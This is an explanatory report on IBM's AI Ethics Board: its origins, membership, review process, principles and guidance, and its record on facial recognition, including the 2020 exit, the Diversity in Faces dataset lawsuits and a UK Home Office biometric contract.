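# IBM's AI Ethics Board: how it was set up, how it works and what effect it has had

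## What is the board, and how did IBM come to set it up?

The AI Ethics Board is a committee of senior managers at IBM, the American computing company. IBM has renamed it the Responsible Technology Board. The board writes IBM's rules on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), reviews products and contracts that raise ethical doubts, and can block a sale. Its members come from research, marketing, product development, legal and other departments. Outsiders take an interest in the board because IBM sells AI to banks, hospitals and governments, whose decisions can seriously affect people's lives, and because critics suspect that technology companies set up ethics bodies mainly for show.

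Francesca Rossi, the computer scientist who co-chairs the board, said in Carnegie Council's podcast interview *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022) that its members are the top people of their divisions, so they can carry out what the board decides. The members IBM (2024) named in a report on the board's first five years include the chief sustainability officer, a general manager for data and AI software, a research fellow and a specialist in technology policy. The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of IBM's most senior leaders, oversees the board. Every seat, as Rossi describes the board, belongs to a part of IBM. The company deliberately has no external advisory board on AI ethics. Rossi argued that it does better to work with many outside organisations than to listen to a fixed handful of advisers.

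That arrangement is open to the charge of "ethics-washing", which was already current in the board's early days. Times-Republican's *Real or artificial?* (2019) quoted Ben Wagner, an AI researcher at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, who used the term for a superficial effort, mostly for the benefit of the public or lawmakers, that a company uses to head off regulation. Wagner was commenting on Google, and argued that an ethics board needs an institutional framework to hold it accountable. World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021), by contrast, presented IBM as an example that could encourage other organisations to adopt technology ethics.

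### From a working group to a mandate

Rossi had been a computer science professor at the University of Padua. She researched constraint reasoning and preferences, or how a machine can find solutions that satisfy stated conditions and rankings. According to IBM's profile *Francesca Rossi*, a year at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute turned her towards ethical questions. She told the Carnegie Council interviewer that she was the only computer scientist among 50 fellows there, and that the others did not care about her latest theorem but asked what AI would do to society. She then went to work for a company instead of returning to the university because she wanted to influence how people used AI in practice.

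She joined IBM in 2015 with a mandate to work on AI ethics and brought together 40 colleagues to explore it, according to Green and Lim (2021) in *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI*. Brian Green works at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, which wrote the IBM case study jointly with the World Economic Forum, where Daniel Lim was a fellow. Green and Lim say the group's research led to a paper in which IBM made a set of public commitments.

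*Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems* appeared in September 2016, with Guruduth Banavar, then IBM's chief science officer for cognitive computing, as its only named author. The first commitment it listed was an internal "IBM Cognitive Ethics Board", named after "cognitive computing", the company's preferred term for AI at the time. The board was to "discuss, advise and guide" the ethical development and deployment of AI systems, wording that gave it no power to block them. The other commitments were staff education, a research programme, participation in outside initiatives on AI ethics, and regular meetings with academics, policymakers and campaigners.

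Other parts of the paper were closer to what the board later did. Banavar wrote that a company should define an AI system's business purpose, and find it ethically acceptable, before development starts. One way was to make an ethics adviser's assessment part of product management. Banavar also proposed field-testing the design for ethical problems and giving users a channel to report them afterwards. The paper recommended these steps but did not assign them to the new board.

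A later summary of the Forum's case study shows how the story changed in the retelling. Ganapini (2021), in *Responsible Use of Technology*, gives the board's task as to "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)". The words in brackets are not in the 2016 commitment. They describe what the board had become by 2021. (Marianna Ganapini disclosed that she was working with a research team under Rossi.)

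In May 2018 IBM published its Principles for Trust and Transparency, three short statements about AI and data. The board's mandate followed in 2019.

### Did the board begin in 2018 or 2019?

Sources differ on when IBM formed the board. According to a September 2021 Reuters story carried by NDTV, IBM and Google established ethics committees in 2018, a year after Microsoft. According to IBM's five-year report, the company "first" formed the board in 2019. In a separate retrospective, IBM wrote that the board "received its mandate in 2019". The retrospective's wording is compatible with the Reuters date, since a committee can exist before it has a mandate.

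Rossi gave a similar account in the Carnegie Council interview. At the beginning, she said, the board was less able to make decisions. Members used it to discuss AI ethics and learn what other divisions were doing, which she thought reasonable while people were still working out how the subject related to their jobs. Early on, the board produced a glossary because staff in different parts of IBM were using the same terms with different meanings. After a while, the company realized it needed a board whose decisions the divisions would adopt, and restructured it.

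There is little evidence that a board of this kind met in 2018. When Rossi described her duties to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2019) in January 2019, she said she worked with the research, legal, communications and policy divisions to coordinate their activities, but she did not mention a board. The governance chapter of IBM's *2018 Corporate Responsibility Report*, published in 2019, does not mention one either. The omission is notable because the chapter covers many committees, even a working group on corporate responsibility and a council of 17 senior managers on business risk.

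In the following year's report, by contrast, IBM described an AI Ethics Board that had two co-chairs, reported to the highest levels of the company, and had a network of "focals", employees who act as first contacts for AI ethics in their business units. IBM also reported that in 2019 it had created a Privacy Advisory Committee at the level of senior vice-president and widened the mission of its Chief Privacy Office. In July 2020 Rossi told the interviewer for Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI Report* (2020) that an internal committee helped IBM assess the sensitive aspects of proposed jobs, and that IBM turned down contracts that did not meet its principles.

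Most likely, an advisory group took shape in or before 2018 and IBM gave it decision-making power in 2019. 2019 is the better date for the board as it now exists. Some doubt remains because Rossi did not say what year the restructuring happened, and IBM's phrase "first formed" implies that the board had no predecessor.

### A researcher and a privacy lawyer

From 2019 Rossi co-chaired the AI Ethics Board with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer and a longtime company lawyer. Tapestry Networks' *Christina Montgomery* lists earlier posts as managing attorney, cybersecurity counsel and corporate secretary to IBM's board of directors, and Worth's *Christina Montgomery* puts her time as secretary at more than four years.

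Rossi explained the pairing only as "privacy and ethics together". IBM's report for 2019 presents that year's changes as a way to unify the company's strategy for cybersecurity, privacy, AI ethics and data. The pairing also made practical sense. IBM had had a chief privacy officer since 2000, and the privacy office already worked with each business unit. It had also just taken the whole company through preparations for the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Montgomery's office had staff in the divisions and procedures that people were used to following, which an ethics committee starting from nothing would have lacked. IBM later built its wider system for governing AI by expanding the privacy programme.

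Rossi knew what the technology could and could not do. Much of what IBM had promised in its principles was still a research problem. Rossi said in 2022, for example, that there were only partial solutions for explaining an AI system's output, and that a doctor, a patient and an auditor would each need a different explanation of the same recommendation. The board therefore needed someone who could tell when a product team was promising more than its methods could deliver. Neither chair headed a division that sold AI.

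### The principles and the pillars

The board's reviews are meant to keep projects in line with IBM's three principles of 2018. The first is that "the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence". IBM added that AI should extend human capability and benefit everyone, and promised to support training for people who would have to work with it. The second is that clients own their data and the insights that IBM's systems draw from it. This assurance is as much commercial as ethical, and natural for a company whose customers are other businesses. The third is that new technology "must be transparent and explainable". IBM said companies should be clear about who trains their AI systems, what data they use in training and, above all, what went into an algorithm's recommendations.

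Principles at this level do not tell a programmer what to do on a given morning, a point that Rossi made herself. The board's work was to turn them into methods, for instance a procedure by which development teams could detect and reduce bias in their models. IBM also broke the idea of trustworthy AI down into properties that a system should have. In the report for 2019 it listed AI that is transparent, explainable, fair and robust. By 2021 there were five "pillars", which Ganapini sets out along with the software that IBM had built for most of them:

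- **Explainability:** when AI plays a part in a decision, people can learn the reasons for it.
- **Fairness:** the system does not discriminate, and developers check it for bias.
- **Robustness:** the system withstands attacks, such as inputs that someone has designed to fool it.
- **Transparency:** developers document the key facts about a model.
- **Privacy:** the company collects only the data it needs, and consumers have clear controls over its use.

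Transparency does not guarantee explainability. A bank could publish full documentation of its lending model and still be unable to tell an applicant why the model turned her down. In an interview with Baram (2021), in *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics*, Rossi named accountability, human agency and AI's effect on the workforce as other important issues.

### A new co-chair, a new name and a wider scope

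Montgomery and Rossi were still co-chairs, and the board still had its old name, when IBM issued the five-year report in November 2024. On 13 May 2025 Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM's Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025) reported that Montgomery was leaving after 30 years to become chief privacy and trust officer at General Motors. An IBM spokesman confirmed the departure but would not discuss whether IBM planned to replace her. IBM now names Betsy Greytok as co-chair with Rossi in the caption to a quotation. The caption gives no appointment date or other post for Greytok, so it is unclear from this source whether the role of co-chair is still tied to the privacy office.

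The new name probably dates from after November 2024. IBM's retrospective mentions it only in passing and gives no date or reason for the change. The office that issued the five-year report was already called the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology, so the phrase was not new to IBM.

The board's scope widened before its name changed. Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), another printing of the Reuters story, reported that the board had begun to discuss implants and wearable devices that connect computers to brains. Montgomery worried that hackers might use them to manipulate thoughts. The mission in the 2024 report covered AI "and other technologies", and IBM now gives quantum computing as an example. The new name no longer mentions AI, which reflects work the board had already been doing for some years. It also no longer mentions ethics, which that earlier work does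 not explain.

IBM has rewritten the principles and pillars too, and here some of the changes are of substance.

| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI should augment human intelligence | Technology should augment human capabilities |
| Data | Clients own their data and the insights from it | Technology should rest on responsible data governance |
| Openness | New technology "must be transparent and explainable" | Technology "should be open and transparent" |
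| Pillars | Explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency, privacy | Transparency, fairness and human value alignment, robustness, privacy |
| Impact dimensions | None | Human agency, societal wellbeing, environmental sustainability |

Explainability is no longer listed separately, although IBM now asks for explanations under transparency. Fairness now includes avoiding hateful content and harmful actions, and robustness covers the unpredictable behaviour of other AI systems. Both additions suit a time when people use chatbots and AI agents that act on their behalf. Privacy now includes respecting copyright. Human agency, which Rossi had mentioned in 2021 as an issue outside the five pillars, has its own heading.

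The data principle has become vaguer. A client could hold IBM to the statement that the client owns its data, but the new wording, "responsible" collection, sharing and use, lets IBM decide what is responsible. The third principle now uses "should" instead of "must", and a general call for information about development, inner workings and use has replaced the demand that companies disclose who trains their systems and on what data. IBM may well keep the stricter commitments in its contracts and internal rules, but the new text gives outsiders a weaker public standard for judging the board's decisions.

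IBM's retrospective describes the spread of generative AI, the arrival of laws such as the European Union's AI Act and growing concern about where data comes from. Any of these could be a reason to revise principles written in 2018, but IBM does not connect them to the new name or the rewording. It presents the current principles as "enduring" and does not mention that they were once worded differently.

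## How does a project get reviewed, and who decides?

A single committee cannot oversee more than 345,000 employees in over 175 countries, as Green and Lim pointed out in 2021. The board therefore shares the work with three other groups. Montgomery and Rossi described how they divide it in an article for IBM in late 2023.

| Layer | Who belongs to it | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Advisory Committee | IBM's most senior leaders | Oversees the board and helps to set the company's strategy and how much risk it will accept |
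| AI Ethics Board | Heads of departments | Makes policy on technology ethics, reviews cases and decides them |
| Focal points | Trained employees with an official role in each business unit | Assess cases, reduce risks and pass some cases to the board |
| Advocacy network | Volunteers from across the company | Promote ethical practice and join the board's working groups |

A project office in the privacy department connects the four layers and helps to set the board's agendas.

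The board had about 20 members in 2021, according to Euronews. Because they head divisions, they can carry out the board's decisions themselves, while junior delegates would first have to persuade their bosses. The drawback is that some members who judge a doubtful contract also run the divisions that would earn money from it. When Rossi described the process in her Carnegie Council interview, she mentioned no rule that members must step aside when the board discusses their own division's work.

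Focal points are in a similar position. Rossi called a focal point "the person representing the board" in a business unit, while the 2023 article calls focal points representatives of the business unit. Both descriptions fit, because a focal point knows the unit's projects firsthand but may have to disappoint colleagues who are trying to close a sale.

The argument for having someone inside the unit comes from a case study of IBM that the research firm Gartner published in 2023. Reed's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* summarised the study for IBM's website. Gartner found that project leaders struggle to apply broad principles to a particular use of AI, and that legal teams and review boards often cannot see how the business is using the technology.

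The advocacy network includes members of IBM's employee groups, which people form around a shared background or interest. IBM reported that these groups help inform the board's positions, but did not give volunteers a role in deciding cases. The company's directors also have some oversight. IBM's *Corporate Responsibility Report 2020* lists AI ethics among the risks that the directors' Audit Committee examines. The committee considers risk to IBM as a whole, and the report describes no role for it in reviewing individual projects.

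### From a client's request to a decision

IBM calls its review the Tech Ethics Use Case Assessment. In this invented example, a retail chain asks IBM for software that will rank job applicants and show recruiters the top 50. The answers the chain gets are also invented, but the steps below are the ones that IBM and its staff have described.

The IBM team that wants the contract first takes the request to the focal point in its business unit. Rossi described this as a duty. In Reed's summary, the focal point starts an assessment if someone has identified an ethical issue, which makes a review less certain. A team would easily notice that hiring software is sensitive, but it might never mention a tool that sorts customers' complaints by urgency, because the tool looks harmless even if it ranks complaints in broken English last.

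The focal point then asks what data went into the technology, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later use it to cause harm. For the retail chain, the data would be its past hiring decisions. If its managers had favoured men for warehouse jobs, the software could learn to do the same. Recruiters in New York and Berlin would use the rankings, so the focal point would need to consider both New York City's law on automated hiring tools and the European Union's AI Act. The chain might also one day use the same scoring method to choose which existing staff to lay off.

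According to Reed's summary, the focal point also considers whether the project would violate anyone's rights, whether it complies with privacy law and industry regulations, and whether it fits IBM's principles and pillars. The focal point also consults past cases and a list of uses that need the board's approval. The list is an important safeguard because it takes the choice away from the focal point. Reed does not reproduce it, so it is unclear from the summary whether hiring software is on it.

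A focal point can settle a low-risk case alone. If the chain had wanted only a program for booking interview rooms, the review would probably have ended with the focal point. Gartner counted this as a benefit, since simple projects move faster and the board has more time for difficult ones. But it also makes the focal point's judgement final in every case they don't escalate, and neither Reed nor Rossi described anyone rechecking those cases.

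Software that ranks applicants carries more risk, so the focal point completes a formal risk assessment and sends the case up. The whole board discusses it. Rossi described three possible results:

- **Approval:** the team can go ahead with the project as it stands.
- **Approval with guardrails:** the team can go ahead if the contract includes certain limits, such as restrictions on how the client may use the product.
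- **Refusal:** IBM does not deliver the product, because the technology is not good enough, the use is unacceptable or the client's values conflict with IBM's.

In the invented case, the board allows the sale with guardrails. The chain must test the rankings for bias before launch, let recruiters see every applicant and agree never to score existing staff. If the chain had insisted on automatically rejecting low scorers, the board might well have refused the sale.

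There is some evidence that the board would draw the line there. Jon Lester, who leads technology for IBM's human resources department, presented to the board several times before joining it. In IBM's *Balancing innovation and trust*, a collection of board members' statements for the fifth anniversary, Lester credited the board's advice with helping to ensure that "humans will continue to make decisions about humans". An anniversary tribute is weak evidence of how the board behaves, but it shows that IBM's own personnel software went before the board, as clients' projects did.

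Contractual guardrails give IBM grounds to object if the chain starts scoring its staff, but IBM has to find out first, which may be hard once the client is running the software itself. Rossi did not explain who checks that clients keep to the terms.

The last step is to share the result. IBM (2023) told members of its online AI community that all employees, not just focal points, can see the results of the board's reviews. A focal point in another country who received a similar request could look up the retail case and see what the board had required, as could a sales team before promising a client anything. IBM did not say whether employees can read the board's reasons or only its conclusions, and it did not offer the public access to the results.

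The board can also get involved much earlier, and for longer, than in this example. IBM consulted it from the first concept of the Digital Health Pass, a product for sharing health information during the COVID-19 pandemic. The worry was that "vaccine passports" might invade people's privacy or exclude some people. IBM reported that the board took part during development and that reviews continued as the product came into use.

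### Do refusals bind, and can anyone appeal?

A refusal appears to bind the business unit. Rossi said of such cases, "we don't deliver it", which fits the purpose of the board's restructuring. Dobrin and Montgomery, then IBM's chief AI officer and chief privacy officer, wrote in 2021 that the board had "centralized governance and decision-making authority". Early in the pandemic, the board turned down at least one client's request, for software to detect fevers.

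These accounts come from people who ran the board or worked alongside it. IBM's five-year report lists "governance and decision-making" as part of the board's mission, but it contains no rules of procedure, such as how many members must agree to refuse a project. In Futurum Group's *The Six Five Insider with Christina Montgomery* (2024), a host asked Montgomery whether there was a vote or a way to raise a red flag. She replied "absolutely", then talked about testing and improving IBM's tools, but did not describe a vote or say who could halt a project.

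It is even less clear whether a business unit can appeal. None of Rossi's description of the process, Reed's summary and the five-year report mentions appeals. The Policy Advisory Committee would be the obvious place for one, since it oversees the board and helps decide how much risk the company will take. IBM's descriptions of the committee do not make clear whether it can overturn a decision. Even without a formal procedure, a division head who lost a large contract could presumably complain to the senior leaders who sit on the committee.

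A team may have less need to appeal than to revise its proposal. The board can approve a project with guardrails, so a team that expects a refusal has good reason to offer a narrower version. For example, the team could resubmit the retail chain's software without the automatic rejections. This is a sensible way to improve projects, and it also means that a low number of outright refusals would not prove that the board was lenient.

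### One programme for privacy and AI

IBM combines its ethics reviews with its existing privacy work in what it calls the Integrated Governance Program. According to the IBM report, the company expanded its privacy programme so that it could reuse many of the same processes and systems. Privacy reviewers already ask what personal data a product uses and why, and an ethics reviewer assessing hiring software needs the same information.

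IBM says the programme moved it from a "more reactive" approach to continuous compliance. It does this partly through an "AI Baseline", a set of principles common to various regulations and voluntary commitments. The board contributes to the baseline, and business units can work to it instead of starting afresh with each new law. Each unit has its own leads for privacy and AI, alongside the focal points, and IBM stresses that the units themselves are accountable.

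The programme also covers the data and models from which IBM builds its products. According to IBM's report for 2023, staff used its clearance process for data and models extensively when they created Granite, the company's family of language models. Montgomery told the Futurum Group hosts that this work allows IBM to offer customers indemnities, which are promises to cover certain legal claims over copyright and other intellectual property. Another gain, according to IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), is better tracking of "model and data lineage", the record of where data came from and which models used it. If IBM learned that it had no right to a data set, good records would show which models were affected.

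Clearance does not replace the Use Case Assessment, because the retail chain's software could still rank applicants unfairly even if its model was trained only on lawful data.

IBM's account of these improvements is plausible, but it includes no measurements, such as how long reviews took before and after the change. Combining ethics with compliance may also lead staff to assume that a lawful project is acceptable, even though a project can satisfy every regulation and still conflict with IBM's principles. The board's case reviews are the main protection against this.

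### Rules, white papers and training

The board's other main job is to write guidance. In 2023 it published a white paper on foundation models, large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The paper sorts the risks into those familiar from older AI, those that generative AI makes worse and those that are new, and suggests ways to reduce them.

That paper became the basis for the AI Risk Atlas, IBM's freely available catalogue of more than 60 risks, from the first stages of an AI system's development to its use. The Atlas describes the possible impact of each risk and gives practical examples. Montgomery said in 2024 that the work started with the board, where every business unit had a representative who could help identify new risks.

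The Atlas is also part of watsonx.governance, software that IBM sells to help companies manage their AI systems. The software includes a questionnaire that identifies the risks relevant to a particular use case and builds a risk profile from them. The retail chain could complete the questionnaire for its hiring software. IBM therefore has a commercial reason to keep the Atlas up to date, but also a reason to favour the kinds of risk that its software can help manage. In IBM's anniversary collection, John Thomas, a board member who leads teams of solution architects, described the board itself as a model for clients who want to set up their own.

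A second white paper, *Augmenting Human Intelligence*, turns the first of IBM's principles into practical advice. It calls for people to oversee decisions and remain responsible for them, and offers case studies and performance indicators that a company can use to check whether AI is helping its staff. The board then published worked examples of the indicators and a study of the AI assistants that IBM's consultants use.

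The board also supports training. Every employee takes some AI ethics education each year, which Rossi said is part of the course on IBM's rules of business conduct. IBM reported full participation in that course in 2020 and 2023. Developers have more detailed modules. Every business unit must also adopt "ethics by design", a method for building ethical checks into development, and IBM issued an internal playbook for it in 2021.

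IBM also extends the training to other companies. It aimed to reach 1,000 business partners by the end of 2022 (IBM, 2022) and later announced that it had exceeded the target. Its next goal was to train 1,000 technology suppliers by 2025, and it had reached more than 600 by the end of 2023. These figures measure attendance and do not show whether anyone later designed a product differently or reported a doubtful one.

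Some of the board's policy work is prompted by emerging technologies rather than by a client's request. In its 2020 report IBM wrote that ethical governance should extend to quantum computing and neurotechnologies. In 2021, for example, the board discussed devices that connect computers to brains. Montgomery saw a danger of hacking, but also a benefit, because the devices could help people with impairments control their movements. IBM did not mention neurotechnology in its five-year report, so it is unclear whether the discussion led to a rule.

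### How many cases has the board reviewed?

The ethics and governance sections and the social and governance data tables of IBM's 2020 report do not give the number of cases reviewed, changed or refused. Neither does the responsible technology section of its report for 2023, nor the five-year report on the board. Rossi said only that the board refuses projects "in some cases". Without totals, an outsider cannot tell what share of projects the board refuses, or how many cases focal points settle before the board hears of them.

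IBM does publish figures of this kind about its suppliers. Its 2020 report shows that 46 suppliers had full audits of their labour, safety and environmental practices that year. Auditors also returned to 24 suppliers that had 273 earlier breaches between them, and found that the suppliers had fixed 213. Similar figures for the board would show how many cases it heard and how many it changed or refused. Confidentiality may prevent IBM from naming the clients, but it is a poor reason to withhold the totals.

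## Which decisions can be traced to the board?

The clearest case is a refusal early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when a client asked IBM to customise its facial recognition technology to spot fevers and face coverings. Montgomery said the board declined because manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on people's privacy, since nobody would keep photographs for an AI database. Her explanation appears in Claims Journal's *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control*, a reprint of the 2021 Reuters story on ethics committees at IBM, Google and Microsoft.

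A guard with a thermometer can turn away a feverish visitor without taking a picture. This argument does not depend on the software's accuracy, so a better algorithm would not have changed the answer. The short version that Reuters printed does not mention the drawback that the guard has to stand close to people who may be infectious. Reuters did not name the client or say what the contract was worth.

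Reuters wrote that IBM announced the end of its face recognition service "six months later", but that timing cannot be right. IBM made the announcement on 8 June 2020, and nobody had reported COVID-19 six months before that. The refusal probably came two or three months before the announcement, and about five months before it at most. The error does not cast doubt on Montgomery's account of the decision.

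Other decisions on particular projects are hard to trace to the board. Rossi did not name any refused clients in the Carnegie Council interview. IBM says that the board took part in developing the Digital Health Pass, but not how the board changed the product. Outsiders most often associate IBM's ethics with a much bigger decision, its exit from facial recognition, but the board's role in that decision is uncertain.

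### What IBM gave up in 2020

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, announced the exit in a letter to two senators and three members of the House of Representatives. Bernoff's *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints the full letter with a commentary. Krishna wrote it after the deaths of George Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor, and most of it concerns police reform and education. In the section on technology, he wrote that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". He added that IBM opposed the use of any technology, including other vendors' facial recognition, for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights. He also called for a national dialogue on whether the police should use facial recognition.

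Krishna called AI in policing a powerful tool for keeping citizens safe, provided that someone tests it for bias and audits the tests. He also encouraged the use of body cameras and data analytics. He did not define "general purpose", which mattered three years later.

IBM gave reporters more detail about what it would stop doing. According to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, the company would no longer market, sell or update its face recognition products but would support existing clients as needed. Rivero (2020), in *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM's facial recognition program*, cited an email from IBM saying that the company had also ended research and development and was not using the technology itself. It would keep developing software that recognises objects, for instance to help farm machines identify crops.

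### Why did IBM leave?

The withdrawal began well before the letter. Rivero reported that in September 2019 IBM quietly removed its "Detect Faces" tool from its public API, which let outside developers build IBM's software into their own. IBM told him that it had since been reducing the service for existing clients over several months. It also told Axios that the decisions had taken months and that customers already knew of them. Floyd's murder on 25 May 2020 therefore cannot explain why IBM started to withdraw. The change of chief executive cannot explain it either, because CRN's *Arvind Krishna* dates Krishna's appointment to January 2020.

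Criticism of the product goes back further, to early 2018, when Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research published Gender Shades, a test of commercial face analysis systems. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) gives IBM's error rates as 0.3% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. IBM's gap was the widest in the study. *A phenomenological perspective on AI ethical failures* (Wen and Holweg, 2023) makes clear that the task was to classify a face as male or female, so the figures do not show how often IBM's software would have mistaken one person for another.

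IBM first responded by repairing the software. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of its Watson AI system, said a new model with more balanced data was already available. Five months later IBM reported it had cut the error rate almost tenfold. A follow-up study by Buolamwini and Inioluwa Raji in January 2019 found that all the companies in the original test had made changes to reduce the bias. Wen and Holweg, who compared how four technology companies handled criticism of facial recognition, call IBM's strategy "improvement" for this reason.

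Krishna's letter was mainly about surveillance and profiling, which an accurate system can make easier. Inaccuracy alone would have given IBM less reason to leave in 2020 than in 2018, because the error rates had fallen. Gender Shades probably mattered because it drew public attention to the whole technology, and that attention continued after the error rates fell. IBM's attempt to supply fairer training data then caused a second controversy, over privacy, six months before it withdrew the tool.

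Analysts who follow IBM noted that facial recognition brought in little revenue, according to Alabama Public Radio, and this made the decision easier. Bernoff thought IBM had combined a moral position with a practical one, since it would also avoid lawsuits and boycotts over a product open to abuse. IBM also stood to gain some publicity. WARC, a marketing research service, has an entry on the episode as an IBM campaign.

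The protests best explain the announcement itself. IBM had told customers privately, and it went public two weeks after Floyd's death, in a letter about racial justice. Within days, Amazon and Microsoft also announced limits on selling facial recognition to American police. The three companies had different ethics committees and products, so the pressure they shared explains the timing better than anything inside IBM. Krishna, as a new chief executive, may have been more willing than his predecessor to speak publicly, but this is a guess.

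### Did the board make the decision?

The board was probably consulted. It received its mandate in 2019, when IBM was making the decision, and its members ran the divisions that the exit would affect. By early 2020 it was also judging at least one request for facial recognition. This makes it hard to believe that the subject never came up, but it is weaker evidence than a statement from someone who was there.

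The evidence that the board made the decision is much weaker. Krishna's letter refers to the Principles for Trust and Transparency, which the board applies in its reviews, but does not mention the board. IBM's representatives did not mention it either in the statements that Axios and Rivero reported. Wen and Holweg's history of the exit also omits it, although they collected 166 media reports and 48 company documents for their comparison of the four companies.

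Reuters did not credit the board with the exit, though it interviewed Montgomery and opened its story with a list of technologies that ethics panels had curbed. IBM's entry on that list is the client's request. The exit appears later, in a single sentence directly after the fever case. A reader could easily conclude that the fever case led to the exit, but Reuters did not write that.

Top management normally decides whether to end a product line and the research behind it. The evidence is consistent with management acting on the board's advice, confirming its recommendation or simply informing it of the decision. In the fever case, IBM had already been reducing its facial recognition service for months when the board refused to customise it for one client, so the company may have given up little by refusing. However, the reason Montgomery gave was specific to the client's plan and would have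 applied to a thriving product too.

### The Diversity in Faces photographs

The privacy controversy of 2019 concerned Diversity in Faces, a dataset IBM released that January to help researchers make facial recognition fairer. It contained annotations of a million photographs of faces. In March, the NBC reporter Olivia Solon revealed that IBM had taken the photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing website, without asking the photographers or the people in them.

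The pictures came from a collection under Creative Commons licences, through which photographers let others reuse their pictures. The people pictured are not party to these licences. According to Santa Clara University's *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses*, the annotations included facial geometry and skin tone, and some photographers were disconcerted to learn of them. IBM would remove a picture if the photographer emailed a link to it, but photographers had no easy way to tell which of their pictures IBM had used.

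IBM replied that it had taken care to comply with privacy principles and had restricted access to verified researchers. Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) quoted Jessamyn West, who had found 15 of her images in the dataset. Her objection, which applies even if every researcher with access behaved well, was less about what IBM would do with her face than about "mission creep", in which people give permission for their images to be used for one purpose and a company uses them for another.

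In 2020 Illinois residents sued IBM under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which restricts the collection of data such as face geometry without consent. IBM argued that the law did not apply to photographs, but the judge rejected that argument and let most of the case proceed, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*. Both parties later agreed to end the case, so no court ruled on whether IBM had broken the law. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports this agreement and implies that there was a settlement, but gives no terms.

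Companies that had obtained the dataset also faced lawsuits. Amazon and Microsoft won theirs, mainly because the events had too little connection with Illinois. The courts also found that neither company had used the dataset to improve its own facial recognition. Google won an early ruling but settled in October 2025. MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025) describes the terms as unspecified.

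It would be unfair to count the dataset as a failure of the board without knowing whether the board saw it. IBM released it in January 2019 and must have prepared it in 2018, when the board was at most an advisory group. Wen and Holweg point out that IBM pursued fairness at the expense of privacy. A committee led by an AI researcher and a chief privacy officer should be well placed to notice such a conflict, and IBM's later process for clearing data includes checking where the material came from. But there is no evidence here that the Flickr affair led IBM to adopt either arrangement.

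### Has IBM kept its promise?

Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* reported a contract two months after Krishna's letter. IBM was to supply the platform through which British police would search several databases for matches. The search algorithm belonged to the existing Police National Database, not to IBM, a distinction that also arose in a larger contract.

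In its award notice the Home Office (2023), the British ministry for policing and immigration, dated that contract 28 June 2023. It first listed the value as £65.7 million. The corrected figure is £54.7 million, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics and general purpose fear*. The contract runs for five years, and the ministry can extend it by three. IBM took over a biometric matching platform that Fujitsu had built, and was to develop it in five stages:

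1. IBM takes over the existing service, with which police compare marks from crime scenes with fingerprints on file.
2. The platform adds the other kinds of fingerprint search that police use.
3. Immigration records move to the platform, along with an algorithm for matching faces.
4. Records from passports, the settlement scheme for European Union citizens and the new border system follow.
5. Police gain the ability to match faces.

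The ministry's 2022 tender notice, Find Tender's *Biometrics Matcher Platform and associated Services*, already listed police face matching as the fifth stage, so IBM knew of it when it bid.

Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and The Verge, brought the contract to wider attention. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused IBM of stepping over "the body and memory of George Floyd" to win it. The platform performs one-to-many matching, which compares one face with a whole database, whereas unlocking a phone compares a face only with the owner's. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, said that no use of one-to-many facial recognition was compatible with human rights law, and that the dangers were greater in policing and immigration.

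IBM spokesman Imtiaz Mufti replied that the company still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition and that nobody used the platform for mass surveillance. He said the platform helped police and immigration officers identify suspects from fingerprints and photographs and could not process video, which a system would typically need to pick faces out of a crowd.

This defence works if Krishna's letter is read narrowly. Google had used almost the same phrase in December 2018, when it declined to offer "general-purpose facial recognition APIs", meaning tools that any customer could use for any purpose. A system built for one ministry is not general-purpose in that sense. The award notice also separates the platform from the matching software that runs on it, so IBM could be integrating another company's algorithm without developing its own.

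The defence is weaker against IBM's other statements from 2020. Rivero understood from IBM that the company had stopped developing and selling facial recognition tools to any client, with no exception for custom work. Krishna's opposition extended to other vendors' technology, so the use matters, whoever wrote the algorithm. In September 2020, as Wilding noted, IBM also warned that one-to-many systems were the type of facial recognition most likely to be used for abuses such as mass surveillance and racial profiling. Mufti's reference to suspects is also incomplete, because the fourth stage adds the records of passport holders, most of whom are not suspected of anything, though the award notice does not state whether police may search their photographs.

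IBM therefore kept its promise in the narrowest sense but went against the impression it had given. According to TechSpot, the letter has been hard to find on IBM's website since early 2022, when the company apparently removed it. The apparent removal came before the contract, but only the timing connects the two.

In December 2025 Britain's Home Office published *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm*, a summary of independent tests of software from the biometrics company Idemia. The software is for a new national service that the ministry calls "strategic facial matching", a term that also appears in IBM's contract. The shared term suggests, but does not prove, that Idemia's algorithm will run on IBM's platform. Liberty Investigates reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the ministry expected its new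 algorithm to be in operation in 2026.

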